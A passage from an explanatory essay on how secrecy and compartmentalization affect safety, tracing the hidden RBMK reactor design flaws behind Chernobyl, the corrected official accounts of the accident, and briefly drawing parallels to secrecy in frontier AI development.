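# How secrecy affects safety: the RBMK reactor flaws and classified AI

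## Compartmentalization, classification and the safety information they restrict

Compartmentalization divides a project so that each person, however trusted, learns only what their own task requires. Armies, intelligence services and weapons laboratories use it to limit what a spy or a careless employee can give away. It can also make a project more dangerous, because someone who knows that a machine has a defect may be in a different compartment from the people who run the machine or could repair it. The best-known example is the RBMK, the Soviet graphite-moderated, water-cooled power reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. In *Chernobyl* (1992), the physicists Shlyakhter and Wilson blamed the disaster largely on secrecy and concluded that a technological society that hides its accidents will eventually have more of them. The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence,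 where companies keep much of their work secret and governments have reasons to classify some of it.

### Who may know what

A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people it has cleared and penalizing disclosure. The American rules come from Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They were still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system. An official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, if it belongs to one of eight listed categories, and if the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. One of those categories covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures, projects". Officials can therefore classify a description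 of a plant's weak point because a saboteur could exploit it, even though engineers need the same description to fix the problem.

Under Obama's order, a person may see classified information only if the agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know, which is an official determination that they require that specific information for an authorized government task. Compartmentalization works through the need-to-know requirement, so a clearance alone does not give access to every file. In *Security Classification of Information*, a study written for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Quist describes how a scientist may be unable to discuss a problem with a colleague in the next group who holds the same clearance. For the most sensitive work, a few senior officials can also create a special access program, which has tighter rules than the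 information's classification level would normally require and deliberately limits access to a small number of people.

The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. It also lets people who hold classified information challenge its status, and lets an agency head disclose it to uncleared people when there is an imminent threat to life. These safeguards are poorly suited to a hidden design flaw, because only people who already have access to the information can bring a challenge, and an agency head must know of the danger and think it imminent before using the emergency clause. Appeals are also slow. ISOO counts more than 1,200 waiting before the panel that gives the final ruling on declassification, over half of them there because an agency missed its own deadline. In *Roundtable Review 15-11*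 (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), the legal scholar Sudha Setty notes that American officials have used nuclear secrecy not only to protect the country but also to cover up malfunctions, the kind of concealment the order forbids.

Companies restrict their own information through trade secrecy, which they enforce through contract and commercial law rather than classification. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are both lawful, so a customer or rival who finds a flaw by either means has not stolen a trade secret.

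The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power. The historian Shapin (2021) explains in *Loose Talk* that the restriction applied regardless of who had worked the data out, or where, and that such knowledge was later called "born secret". Read literally, the 1946 text would have restricted even a reactor defect that an independent physicist found with pencil and paper.

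### How the practice became standard

The US government had almost no framework for secrecy before the 1940s, as Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues point out, and it built most of that framework around the atomic bomb. Civilian research agencies divided up their uranium work in 1940 and 1941, mainly inside laboratories. When the Army took over in 1942 and created the Manhattan Project, it extended this practice to nearly everything else. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* gives two rules, that people could receive information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much of it as their jobs required. Employees worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss other teams' work.

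The Army applied the rules to documents and materials as well as people. Planners split up the blueprints of production plants so that no reader could understand the whole design. They barred suppliers from making and assembling an item in the same place, and plant managers divided their orders for raw materials among several firms. Workers at one uranium plant received a plausible but false account of what they were producing. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose book Shapin reviews, guesses that perhaps 1 per cent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that its goal was an atomic weapon.

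General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and believed that it also made people work better by keeping them to their own tasks. Many of the scientists disagreed. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project could have recognized eighteen months earlier that it could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. Nobody had put two and two together, he said, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". His estimate of eighteen months can't be verified, and he was a committed opponent of the policy. But in the situation he described, each compartment held a fact that looked harmless alone, so no one reached the conclusion that followed from both facts, and no one could pass it on. A safety hazard can go unnoticed in the same way, even when no one is concealing it.

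Groves made one concession on compartmentalization, at Los Alamos. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that technical progress required scientists to talk across specialities, and set up regular colloquia for the division leaders. A memo in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* shows that Oppenheimer sought a compromise between the full exchange most of the scientists wanted and the system Groves preferred. But Congress carried the project's rigid controls on information into peacetime with the 1946 act, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. A note by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, describes the wartime project as the template for secret government programmes during the Cold War and after.

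### Four paths for knowledge of a hazard

Knowledge of a danger helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. There are four routes it may have to take, and some form of secrecy can block each of them.

The shortest path for safety information runs from a machine's designer to its operator, and a company can block it without any classification. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner carried flight-control software called MCAS, and the House Transportation Committee (2020) found that pilots were largely unaware that it existed. Boeing still expected those pilots to cope if it malfunctioned. The company also withheld the result of a simulator test in which its own test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, a condition the pilot called "catastrophic", although federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds.

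Knowledge of an accident may also have to reach other sites with similar equipment or habits. The Soviet Union had a large radiation accident at Kyshtym in 1957. Shlyakhter and Wilson reported in 1992 that some data on it had come out "only recently". For about three decades, then, engineers elsewhere had no published Soviet figures to study.

Safety information can take a third route, from outside critics or independent scientists to the project that needs their findings. After Chernobyl, physicists at a university in Belorussia measured radioactivity themselves, and their results could have been used to check the official ones. Soviet authorities forbade them to publish until 1990.

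Finally, the people who run a project have to tell the people who govern it, because legislators who don't know that a project exists can't ask whether it is safe. Shapin writes that as the bomb neared completion, Groves counted seven members of Congress who had been officially informed that it existed, and that President Roosevelt never told his vice-president, Harry Truman, who learned of it only when he became president. One motive for the secrecy was fear of the enemy, and another was fear that elected politicians might judge the project a waste and stop funding it.

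Need-to-know makes all four journeys harder, even when everyone acts in good faith, because somebody has to decide beforehand who will need a given fact. That works tolerably for a blueprint, but with an unrecognized hazard, the person deciding does not yet know that the fact is important, let alone who will need it.

### The argument that secrecy causes accidents

Shlyakhter had worked on reactor physics in Leningrad before moving to Harvard, where Wilson was a professor of physics. They build their case on an old saying that experience is learning from mistakes, and bitter experience is learning from one's own. They argue that when accidents are secret, operators can learn only from bitter experience, so each plant has to have its own version of a failure that another plant has already had.

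The argument depends on several claims, which do not stand or fall together:

1. Serious accidents have precursors, meaning earlier and smaller accidents or observations that reveal the same weakness. Without a precursor there is nothing for an open system to pass on.
2. The people who lacked the knowledge would have used it. A warning does little for an operator who has no authority to stop the machine, or whose superiors punish delay.
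3. Secrecy was what kept the knowledge from them. Bad management, a feeble regulator or simple indifference can produce the same silence. If the responsible people knew and did nothing, the trouble lay somewhere other than in their access to information.
4. Accidents rarely have a single cause, so more than one action could have prevented them. Reactor engineers call the corresponding design principle defence in depth. It gives openness more chances to work, since a warning need reach only one of the people able to break the chain.
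5. Secrecy about consequences destroys public trust. Officials gain a short respite, and afterwards people disbelieve them even when they are telling the truth.

The fourth claim weakens the argument somewhat, because if an accident has many causes, secrecy is only one of them. Shlyakhter and Wilson also list bad design, bad regulation and bad operation. All of these occurred together in one country under one political system, and Shlyakhter and Wilson do not compare it with a more open country that regulated its reactors equally badly. Their premises support the claim that secrecy makes accidents more likely and removes some of the chances to prevent them, but not the claim in their subtitle that Chernobyl was the "inevitable" result of secrecy. The Boeing example shows that a private firm in a democracy can also keep information from passing from designer to operator, although they describe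 secrecy as characteristic of totalitarian regimes.

Soviet officials often justified secrecy as a way to avoid panic, and much of the secrecy that Shlyakhter and Wilson describe had nothing to do with spies. The two physicists accept that many honourable people sincerely believed secrecy was justified for this reason. Rules that forbid officials to hide their own mistakes will not apply to someone who stays silent to protect the public.

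### What secrecy protects

Secrecy can also protect safety, because some information is dangerous in the wrong hands. Misuse of a stolen weapon design can kill more people than a badly run reactor. Quist argues that a government sometimes has to control information that would give an adversary a significant advantage. Even delaying the adversary's access has some value. In 1940, American physicists voluntarily stopped publishing their results on nuclear fission for fear of helping Germany, and Quist judges that this was probably beneficial.

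Compartmentalization has a mixed record as a barrier to theft. Wartime investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, most of them apparently inadvertent, according to FAS. Soviet agents did far more damage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave them a great deal of information about the bomb's design, and the National Counterintelligence Center records that American counterintelligence learned of the spying at that laboratory only after the war. Fuchs seems, however, to have known little about how the project made plutonium. Compartments are meant to impose this kind of limit, though they may not have been the reason for it here. Secrecy also does less to stop competent rivals who can make the same discoveries themselves. In the spring of 1939, three groups in three countries independently worked out, within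 a few weeks, roughly how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases.

The case for secrecy is strongest for designs and methods that an adversary could copy but could not soon discover alone. It is much weaker for warnings, because an operator can often obey a limit without knowing the secret behind it. Secrecy and safety truly conflict only when nobody can explain the danger without revealing the design.

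The most obvious thing to steal in artificial intelligence is the file containing a frontier model's weights. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and its weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is the main reason some people want to build advanced AI behind government-grade security. Developers look for a model's dangers partly by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had frameworks describing the tests and precautions they intended to adopt as their models grew more capable, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

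Peer review catches errors by having other experts in a field examine a result, and often repeat the work, before anyone relies on it. According to Quist, secrecy weakens this process in two ways. Classification excludes experts without clearance, and the few cleared reviewers may all lack the knowledge needed for a rigorous review. Compartmentalization also excludes colleagues within the same organization. Quist thinks the resulting undetected errors may be among the most expensive consequences of classifying scientific work.

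## The RBMK reactor's defects and the two official accounts of Chernobyl

In August 1986, four months after the explosion of Chernobyl's fourth reactor, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused it by breaking the rules. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), could not check those rules, but it found the account plausible and based its report, INSAG-1, on it. The group's later report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. It gave particular weight to a fault in the shutdown rods that the Soviet delegation had not mentioned. Because of this fault, pressing the button to stop the reactor could make its power surge.

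### Why more steam meant more power

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms. Reactivity measures whether this chain reaction is growing or shrinking. Power rises when reactivity is above zero, holds steady at zero and falls when it is below zero. Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators push the rods into the core to lower reactivity and pull them out to raise it.

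Neutrons leave a splitting atom too fast to split the next one efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. In most power reactors, water both slows the neutrons and carries away heat. If such a reactor loses its water, the neutrons stay fast and the chain reaction fades. The RBMK used graphite as its moderator. Water ran past the fuel in about 1,660 vertical channels and affected the chain reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water because it is much less dense. When the water boiled, more neutrons were free to split uranium, the power rose, and the extra heat made more steam.

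Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity when steam replaces water. Physicists measure it in units of β (beta), the fraction of neutrons that emerge late. More than 99% of neutrons appear the instant an atom splits, and the rest come from the decay of the fragments, up to a minute or so later. While reactivity is below β, the chain reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so it grows slowly enough for people and machinery to respond. Above β, the immediate neutrons are enough by themselves, and the power can multiply many times within a second.

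Losing all the coolant would have lowered reactivity by about 2β in a new RBMK core. In a core that had reached its normal running condition, it would have raised reactivity by 4 to 5β, several times the increase needed for a runaway reaction. The difference came from how operators managed the fuel. Fresh fuel is very reactive, so they started with about 240 additional absorbers fixed in some of the fuel channels. They removed these as the fuel burned up, which let them get more energy from each load. Water then accounted for a larger share of the remaining absorption, so losing it raised reactivity more. Withdrawing control rods had a similar effect. At Chernobyl's first reactor, the measured effect of losing the coolant went from slightly negative with 215 additional absorbers to nearly 5β with 39. The fourth reactor had one additional absorber left in April 1986.

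The designers had calculated that a burst pipe would first add 2β of reactivity, and that reactivity would then fall below zero as the channels emptied, shutting the reactor down. A commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator, led by the engineer Nikolai Steinberg, examined this in a report that the IAEA reprinted as an annex to INSAG-7. The report cited calculations from 1980, 1985 and 1987 showing that the gain would be about 5β and that the reactor would not shut itself down.

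Hot fuel absorbs more neutrons than cool fuel. At high power this outweighed the effect of the steam, so a small rise in power tended to correct itself. At low power the steam had the stronger effect, because the same rise in power increased the volume of steam much more. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, who was in the control room during the accident, explained this in an article for Nuclear Engineering International. Steinberg's commission found no calculations or measurements of the void coefficient below half power, and no rule limiting how long operators could run the reactor at such low power.

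### What the reactivity margin measured

Operators kept some control rods partly inserted so that they could speed up or slow down the chain reaction. The operating reactivity margin (ORM) was the amount of reactivity these rods were holding down, measured in fully inserted rods. At a margin of 30, the fourth reactor's 211 rods together held down as much reactivity as 30 standard rods would if fully inserted. The operating procedures set a normal margin of 26 to 30 at full power. They required the chief engineer's permission to go below 26 and an immediate shutdown at 15.

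Xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, could reduce the margin quickly. At steady power, the chain reaction destroys xenon about as fast as it forms. When operators lower the power, xenon builds up for several hours, and they have to pull out rods to compensate.

Dyatlov called the RBMK the only reactor in the world that was especially dangerous with a small reactivity margin, even though a small margin leaves the rods little reactivity to release if someone withdraws them by mistake. Pulling out rods made the void coefficient more positive and left the shutdown rods at the very top of the core, where they were least effective. The operators knew neither fact. They thought the minimum margin existed to help them keep the power evenly spread through a very large core, and the procedures treated it the same way.

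The operators could not easily read the margin either. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and, according to INSAG, took 10 to 15 minutes to process about 4,000 inputs. When the margin fell too low, no alarm sounded and the automatic protection system did not respond.

### How the shutdown rods could add reactivity

Most of the control rods had an absorber with a 4.5-metre graphite displacer hanging below it. The displacer kept water, which would have absorbed neutrons, out of the space left when operators raised the absorber. When a rod was fully raised, its displacer sat in the middle of the 7-metre-high core, with 1.25 metres of water both above and below it.

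If an operator ordered a shutdown from this position, the rod moved down at 0.4 metres a second. The absorber entered the top of the core and weakened the chain reaction there, while the displacer pushed water out of the bottom. Because the displacer's graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the chain reaction at the bottom grew stronger. The displacer took about three seconds to clear the water below it, and the absorber took nearly nine seconds to reach the middle of the core.

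One rod moving like this had little effect, but many rods starting together from the top could have a large one. The core was almost 12 metres across, so large that distant parts of it barely influenced one another. On the night of the accident, with xenon concentrated in the middle, the upper and lower halves behaved almost as separate reactors, so the rods could shut down the upper half while raising power in the lower half. Engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram, so this became known as the positive scram effect.

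Rods that already stood 1.25 metres or more inside the core had no water left beneath their displacers, so they began to reduce reactivity at once. This is why the margin mattered so much for safety. Steinberg's commission reported the results of calculations made after the accident:

- With a margin of 30 rods, a shutdown strongly reduced reactivity.
- With 15 rods, the legal minimum, it removed less than one β in the first six seconds.
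- With seven rods, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

The control rods were also slow. Full insertion took 18 seconds because each rod had to push through a narrow channel of water that slowed it. The Soviet delegation told the Vienna meeting that the large number of rods made up for their slowness. After the accident, engineers added 24 fast rods to each operating RBMK. These move through gas in channels cooled by a thin film of water, and they remove more than 2β of reactivity in less than 2.5 seconds. Engineers also redesigned the ordinary rods to eliminate the lower column of water and cut their insertion time to 12 seconds, and they put 80 to 90 additional absorbers back into each core.

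### The night of 25 to 26 April 1986

The operators were testing a safety feature. If the station lost outside power, its diesel generators would take some time to start, and the designers had proposed running pumps in the meantime on electricity from the turbine as it slowed down. The station should have tested this before the fourth reactor entered service in December 1983. In a 1982 trial on the third reactor, the turbine had not supplied enough current for long enough, and engineers had tried modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. They planned the next attempt for April 1986, when the fourth reactor was due to shut down for maintenance.

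Operators began lowering the power at 01:06 on 25 April, with a margin of 31 rods. Before 04:00 they had reached half power, 1,600 megawatts of heat. Xenon built up, and at 07:10 the computer showed a margin of 13.2 rods, below the limit of 15, although the calculation omitted 12 automatic rods. At 14:00 the staff isolated the emergency core cooling system, as the test programme required. The controller of the Kiev grid then asked them to postpone the test, so they kept the reactor at half power until 23:10. By then much of the xenon had gone and the margin had recovered to 26 rods.

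The programme called for a test at 700 megawatts, and just after midnight the reactor was close to that. At 00:28, while an operator was switching from one automatic control system to another, the power dropped to about 30 megawatts. A new build-up of xenon was holding the power down, so the operators withdrew rods to raise it, and by about 01:00 they had steadied it at 200 megawatts. Dyatlov decided to run the test at that level. At 01:03 and 01:07 the operators started two extra pumps, so that eight were running instead of the usual six. Water was now entering the core only a few degrees below boiling point, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam.

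At 01:22:30 the station's computer recorded the reactor's state on magnetic tape. Engineers later used the tape to calculate a margin of about eight rods, a figure nobody in the control room had at the time. At 01:23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine. As the turbine ran down, four of the pumps slowed with it, and total coolant flow fell by 10 to 15 per cent over the next 35 seconds. Steinberg's commission found no increase in power during this time and nothing that required anyone to intervene.

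At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the AZ-5 button, which sends the control rods into the core. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was too high and rising too fast. By 01:23:49 a signal indicated that at least one fuel channel had burst. The engineer then logged severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

### What remains uncertain about the trigger

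Steinberg's commission could not establish why the engineer pressed the button. Dyatlov said that the staff had agreed at a briefing to shut down the reactor as part of the test. He remembered that the room was quiet and that the shift foreman gave the order by pointing, without any sign of alarm. Steinberg gave much the same explanation in a later interview with Nuclear Engineering International. This explanation fits the recorded data, which show emergency signals of a power surge only after the button was pressed.

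There is less agreement about whether the rods were enough to destroy the reactor. INSAG wrote that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge. It thought that steam from the slowing coolant had probably added some reactivity and that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". Steinberg's commission was more definite and named pressing the button as the initiating event. In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific supervisor, had compared 13 explanations with the recorded data. They included sabotage, a hydrogen explosion, burst pipes and failing pumps. The institute found that only the effect of the rods was consistent with the data.

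Computer models show the same mechanism but differ on its strength. Soviet experts described three models in a second report, which the IAEA also reprinted. In all three, reactivity dipped for the first second after the rods began to move and then climbed. One model gave a peak of 3.5 times the starting power and another a peak of about 80 times. None reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the shutdown button was pressed. Dyatlov pointed out that the system recorded events only to the nearest second, so the real interval could have been almost four seconds.

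NIKIET, the institute that had designed the reactor, produced the model with the smallest surge. Its analysts concluded that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel and that something else, such as failing pumps, must have contributed. NIKIET had a reason to prefer another cause, though that does not make its calculation wrong. Steinberg's commission rejected the conclusion partly because nobody had demonstrated an additional cause in four years of investigation, and partly because the results depended heavily on the starting conditions. In one study, varying the assumed distribution of power by up to 20 per cent changed the number of fuel assemblies that reached the point of destruction from five to 40.

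The records cannot settle what triggered the accident, because the main diagnostic program did not store power or reactivity, tracked only nine of the 211 rods, and stopped three times in the last hour. Earlier shutdowns provide some indirect evidence. According to Dyatlov, RBMK operators had occasionally seen the same two alarms just after an emergency shutdown and had dismissed them as spurious because no one could explain them. If he was right, the rods had raised the power before, without destroying a reactor. INSAG thought the exact trigger mattered less than the fact that the defect could have caused the accident.

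### What the Soviet delegation left out in Vienna

The meeting ran from 25 to 29 August 1986, and the academician Valery Legasov led the Soviet delegation. The delegation openly described the positive void coefficient but said the main cause was "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. It did not say that the shutdown rods could add reactivity. INSAG acknowledged in 1992 that its first report would have been different if the delegation had revealed this.

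Shlyakhter and Wilson thought the Soviet report was impressive, and Wilson, who was at the meeting, considered the release of so much information unprecedented for a Soviet or Russian government. But the delegates had been told not to meet foreigners or answer their questions, and they could speak freely only after Legasov resisted the instructions. One delegate had removed about six pages on contamination in Belorussia and Russia from the report. He said Legasov had told him to, and Legasov said he was acting on orders from above. The government then declared the report secret within the Soviet Union, even though foreigners could read it.

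Soviet experts had identified the missing cause well before the meeting. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who headed a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, told the institute's director, A. P. Aleksandrov, that the reactor's design was at fault, not the operators. On 9 May he wrote the same to the country's leaders. Later that month, experts from the Ministry of Power listed the faulty design of the rods among the causes. In June, a scientific council chaired by Aleksandrov blamed the accident solely on staff errors. Steinberg's commission judged that the council had paid too little attention to calculations that pointed to the design.

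According to Steinberg, the Politburo concluded in June that the reactor's designers had made crude errors. He does not know why the government then gave the world a different story, but he assumes that the ministry responsible for the design persuaded it to withhold the true causes to save the nuclear industry's reputation. If so, the delegation was not guarding a military secret. Legasov seems to have been uneasy about the omission. Shlyakhter and Wilson cite the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who heard him tell the Soviet Academy of Sciences that October that he had not lied in Vienna but "did not tell the whole truth".

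The delegation had supplied the positions of the rods and the distribution of power just before the accident, and from these data some foreign analysts found that the void coefficient alone could not easily account for the surge the Soviet scientists had described. They proposed the positive scram effect as another source of reactivity, apparently before any Soviet expert had mentioned it in public. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987, four years after their colleagues had observed it in start-up tests.

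### How Steinberg's commission obtained the data

Steinberg had been chief engineer at Chernobyl when the station restarted its surviving reactors, and then joined the Soviet nuclear regulator. In 1989 he told its chairman, Vadim Malyshev, that he and his colleagues had information contradicting Legasov's report. Engineers were modifying every RBMK in ways that made little sense if the operators were the main problem. One of the regulator's inspectors, Alexander Yadrikhinsky, had also concluded that the designers had violated the safety rules. Malyshev warned that an investigation could have serious political consequences, and insisted that it use only verified information. The regulator set up the commission in February 1990.

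Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that managers at NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give the commission the reactor's diagnostic data. The commission also could not get the operating logs. The two institutes belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme and which, he said, had been immune from outside oversight. But prosecutors had collected the documents as evidence for the criminal case against the operators, and the deputy chairman of the Supreme Court let the commission use them. The court kept the radioactive papers in a separate room, where the investigators copied them. Technicians had also deciphered the data from Chernobyl's computer at the Smolensk nuclear station, which had the same type of machine.

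Many people inside the secretive ministry helped the commission. The ministry's institutes had produced most of the important studies of the accident, and some made new calculations at the commission's request. Georgiy Kopchinsky, who headed the atomic energy department of the Council of Ministers, could not support the inquiry openly but asked managers not to obstruct it. The institutes' leaders had blocked the regulator, but the commission could work around them because enough specialists knew the truth and wanted to prevent another accident.

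The commission's report, finished in 1991, found that the reactor's design violated nine articles of the Soviet Union's own nuclear safety regulations. Designers were supposed to list any such violations and get approval for them, but they had listed none, so nobody had devised measures to compensate. The commission also showed that a reactor could have reached a similar condition without anyone breaking a rule, which undermines the claim that only an extremely improbable set of violations could have caused the accident. If a reactor was running at full power with a margin of 26 rods and the automatic system cut the power to 200 or 300 megawatts, xenon could have reduced the margin to less than 15 rods about an hour later. Any attempt to shut down the reactor might then have repeated the accident.

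### Which rules the operators broke

By 1992 INSAG had reexamined the accusations and accepted that several were false. The table compares the main accusations with the findings of INSAG and the two Soviet reports.

| Charge against the operators | Was it a violation? | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts. | No. The limit dates from after the accident. | Low power made the reactor more unstable. |
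| They ran all eight main pumps. | No, but the flow through some pumps exceeded a limit. | The extra flow brought the incoming water closer to boiling. The pumps did not fail. |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system. | INSAG said no, because the chief engineer had approved it. Steinberg's commission said yes. | None. |
| They blocked the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines. | No. Procedures required this at low power. | It probably delayed the explosion. |
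| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums. | Partly. They left it at a lower setting than the rules required, but it still worked. | None. |
| They let the reactivity margin fall below 15 rods. | Yes. | It left the shutdown rods where they could add reactivity. |

The accusation about 700 megawatts came from oral statements by Soviet experts in the week after the Vienna meeting. The accusation about the turbines shows how badly the missing information had misled INSAG, which wrote in 1986 that the automatic shutdown "would have saved the reactor". That shutdown would have inserted the same faulty rods into the core, and INSAG later accepted that the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor at the start of the test instead of half a minute later.

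INSAG still thought the operators' critical actions were "most ill judged". It criticized them most harshly for changing the test on the spot. When they could not reach 700 megawatts, they went ahead at 200, although they knew the plant was in a very different condition from the one the test programme assumed. INSAG argued that they should have stopped while someone evaluated the change. It also blamed them for withdrawing nearly all the rods to positions from which even well-designed rods could not have reduced reactivity quickly. It saw their willingness to run the reactor for about 11 hours without emergency cooling as a sign of poor safety culture, its term for an organization's commitment to safety at every level. INSAG criticized the designers, ministries and regulators for the same failing, and called it "reprehensible" that the fault in the rods had gone uncorrected for so long.

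### Dyatlov's objections

Dyatlov had drawn up the test programme. He was burned and received a severe dose of radiation in the accident, then spent almost four years in prison. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, he accused INSAG of still acting as a prosecutor because it felt bound by its first report. He had an interest in clearing himself, but Steinberg's commission supports him on several technical points.

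INSAG wrote that water had begun to boil at or near the bottom of the core, where steam would have been most dangerous. Dyatlov replied that the extra pumping had raised the pressure there, and with it the boiling point, so boiling began only at the top. The commission also found steam only in the upper part of the core. INSAG did not rule out that the pumps had failed before the power surge. Dyatlov pointed to records of the pumps working normally until the power rose, and their designers reached the same conclusion.

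His defence of the low power level is less convincing. He said he had originally chosen 700 megawatts because he expected to test some steam valves at the same time, and accepted 200 because it was enough for the turbine test. INSAG says the operators could not go higher. With a margin of only about eight rods, they probably had little left to withdraw.

He conceded that they had overlooked the fall in the margin below 15 rods, but thought INSAG had exaggerated its importance. By his figures, the seven missing rods added only 0.14 percentage points of reactivity to a void effect that was already 2.5 to 3 per cent. That may be right for the steam, but it leaves out the shutdown rods. The calculations the commission cited show that these rods gave weak protection at a margin of 15 and became a hazard at a margin of seven. But nobody had told the operators this, and they had no instrument that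 could have warned them in time.

Dyatlov also objected to INSAG's advisers. They included Soviet officials who, he said, had ignored proposals to fix the reactor before the accident and had then misled the world about it. One of them was Armen Abagyan, who directed the Ministry of Power's institute for nuclear plant operation and had been in the Vienna delegation. Steinberg disagrees about Abagyan, who he says was among the first to identify the causes, in May 1986, and did not hide his view even in Vienna.

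In his earlier article, Dyatlov called the reactor's design "the sole reason" for the accident. He judged the operators by what they knew, and they had every reason to believe that the shutdown button would shut down the reactor. INSAG expected them to be cautious even without knowing about the defect, and to stop when the plant was no longer in the state they had planned for. Both positions have some merit. The operators broke a limit they knew about, but they thought it was there to keep the power evenly spread, and INSAG accepts that they did not know how important it was for safety.

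INSAG-7 never became as well known as the account it corrected. By 1992 newspapers had moved on to other stories, and Steinberg says the new report circulated mainly among specialists. Much of the public still remembers the version Legasov gave in Vienna, in which reckless operators switched off the safety systems and blew up their reactor.

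## Who knew of the RBMK defects before 1986, and how much secrecy explains

Steinberg's commission studied the design institutes' reports and letters and concluded that engineers had found every defect in the RBMK's control and shutdown system before the accident and had proposed corrections. Some of the findings stayed inside the ministry that had designed the reactor, while others reached the director of every RBMK station. This difference helps show how much secrecy explains, because secrecy can account only for the inaction of people who did not know about the defects.

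### Two ministries and one reactor

In September 1966 the Soviet government approved a plan for nuclear power stations with a total capacity of 11.9 gigawatts, of which RBMKs would supply 8. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the weapons ministry, took charge of the reactor, including its design, fuel and the scientific supervision of each start-up. The civilian Ministry of Power was responsible for the stations as a whole and ran most of them, including Chernobyl.

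The weapons ministry had its own cities, which people could enter only with special permission. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the ministry's achievements were unique, but that its immunity from oversight had led to self-confidence and even arrogance. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry, so the main nuclear inspectors and the designers had the same employer. In 1975 the committee was one of three official bodies that approved the safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors.

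In *Producing Power* (2015), Sonja Schmid, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, describes how separate professional cultures developed among the physicists and designers of the Soviet nuclear weapons complex and the engineers and planners who ran the power stations. Operators had a great deal of responsibility but lacked access to some details of how the reactors worked, including some that were military secrets.

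The designers also relied heavily on written instructions. A. K. Kalugin of the Kurchatov Institute admitted in 1990 that years of running military reactors without accidents had created a deep-rooted belief that correct instructions guaranteed safety. Steinberg's commission added that the RBMK's instructions had been incorrect. Operators who must prevent accidents by following instructions depend on what the writers know and choose to include.

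### The Leningrad accident of 1975

The first RBMK started up at Leningrad in 1973, and engineers began measuring its void coefficient that year. As at Chernobyl, the effect of losing the coolant grew as the fuel burned up, until it exceeded 5β. At that level, power could become uneven across the core in about three minutes, which made the reactor difficult to control.

On 30 November 1975 an accident at this reactor, which Shlyakhter and Wilson call a partial meltdown, released radioactivity. Officials said a manufacturing defect had destroyed a fuel channel. Steinberg's commission found this explanation unconvincing, mainly because of what the weapons ministry did next.

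In May 1976 the ministry set up a commission to work out basic data for future stations and refine the safety requirements for RBMKs. The resolution that created it dealt with the reactor's physics rather than the quality of its parts. If a pipe burst, steam would add reactivity, and the emergency system would have to stop the chain reaction quickly enough to compensate. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system to do this. The commission asked the institute and NIKIET to check whether the existing system was adequate and to speed up their experiments. Steinberg's commission found in 1991 that nobody had carried out these recommendations. Engineers installed a faster shutdown system only after Chernobyl.

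In 1976 they decided to make the reactor more stable by raising the proportion of uranium-235 in the fuel from 1.8 to 2 per cent and installing automatic controls that responded to conditions in different parts of the core. Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors used the richer fuel from the beginning, but their void coefficient also approached 5β as the fuel burned up.

The ministry did not tell the people in charge of operating RBMKs why the Leningrad reactor had failed. The Chornobyl plant's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, says that operating staff knew practically nothing about that failure or other incidents at Leningrad. Dyatlov, who supervised the 1986 test, testified that he had not known of earlier accidents at reactors of the same type.

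Before the 1975 accident at Leningrad, the operators had been running their reactor with a reactivity margin well below 15 rods, as Dyatlov's staff did at Chernobyl in 1986. If the Chernobyl operators had known that a reactor had already been damaged while running with a low margin, they would have had a reason to treat the limit as more than a way to keep the power evenly spread. They still would not have known about the fault in the shutdown rods, which nobody had measured by 1975.

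### Proposals and studies from 1977 to 1982

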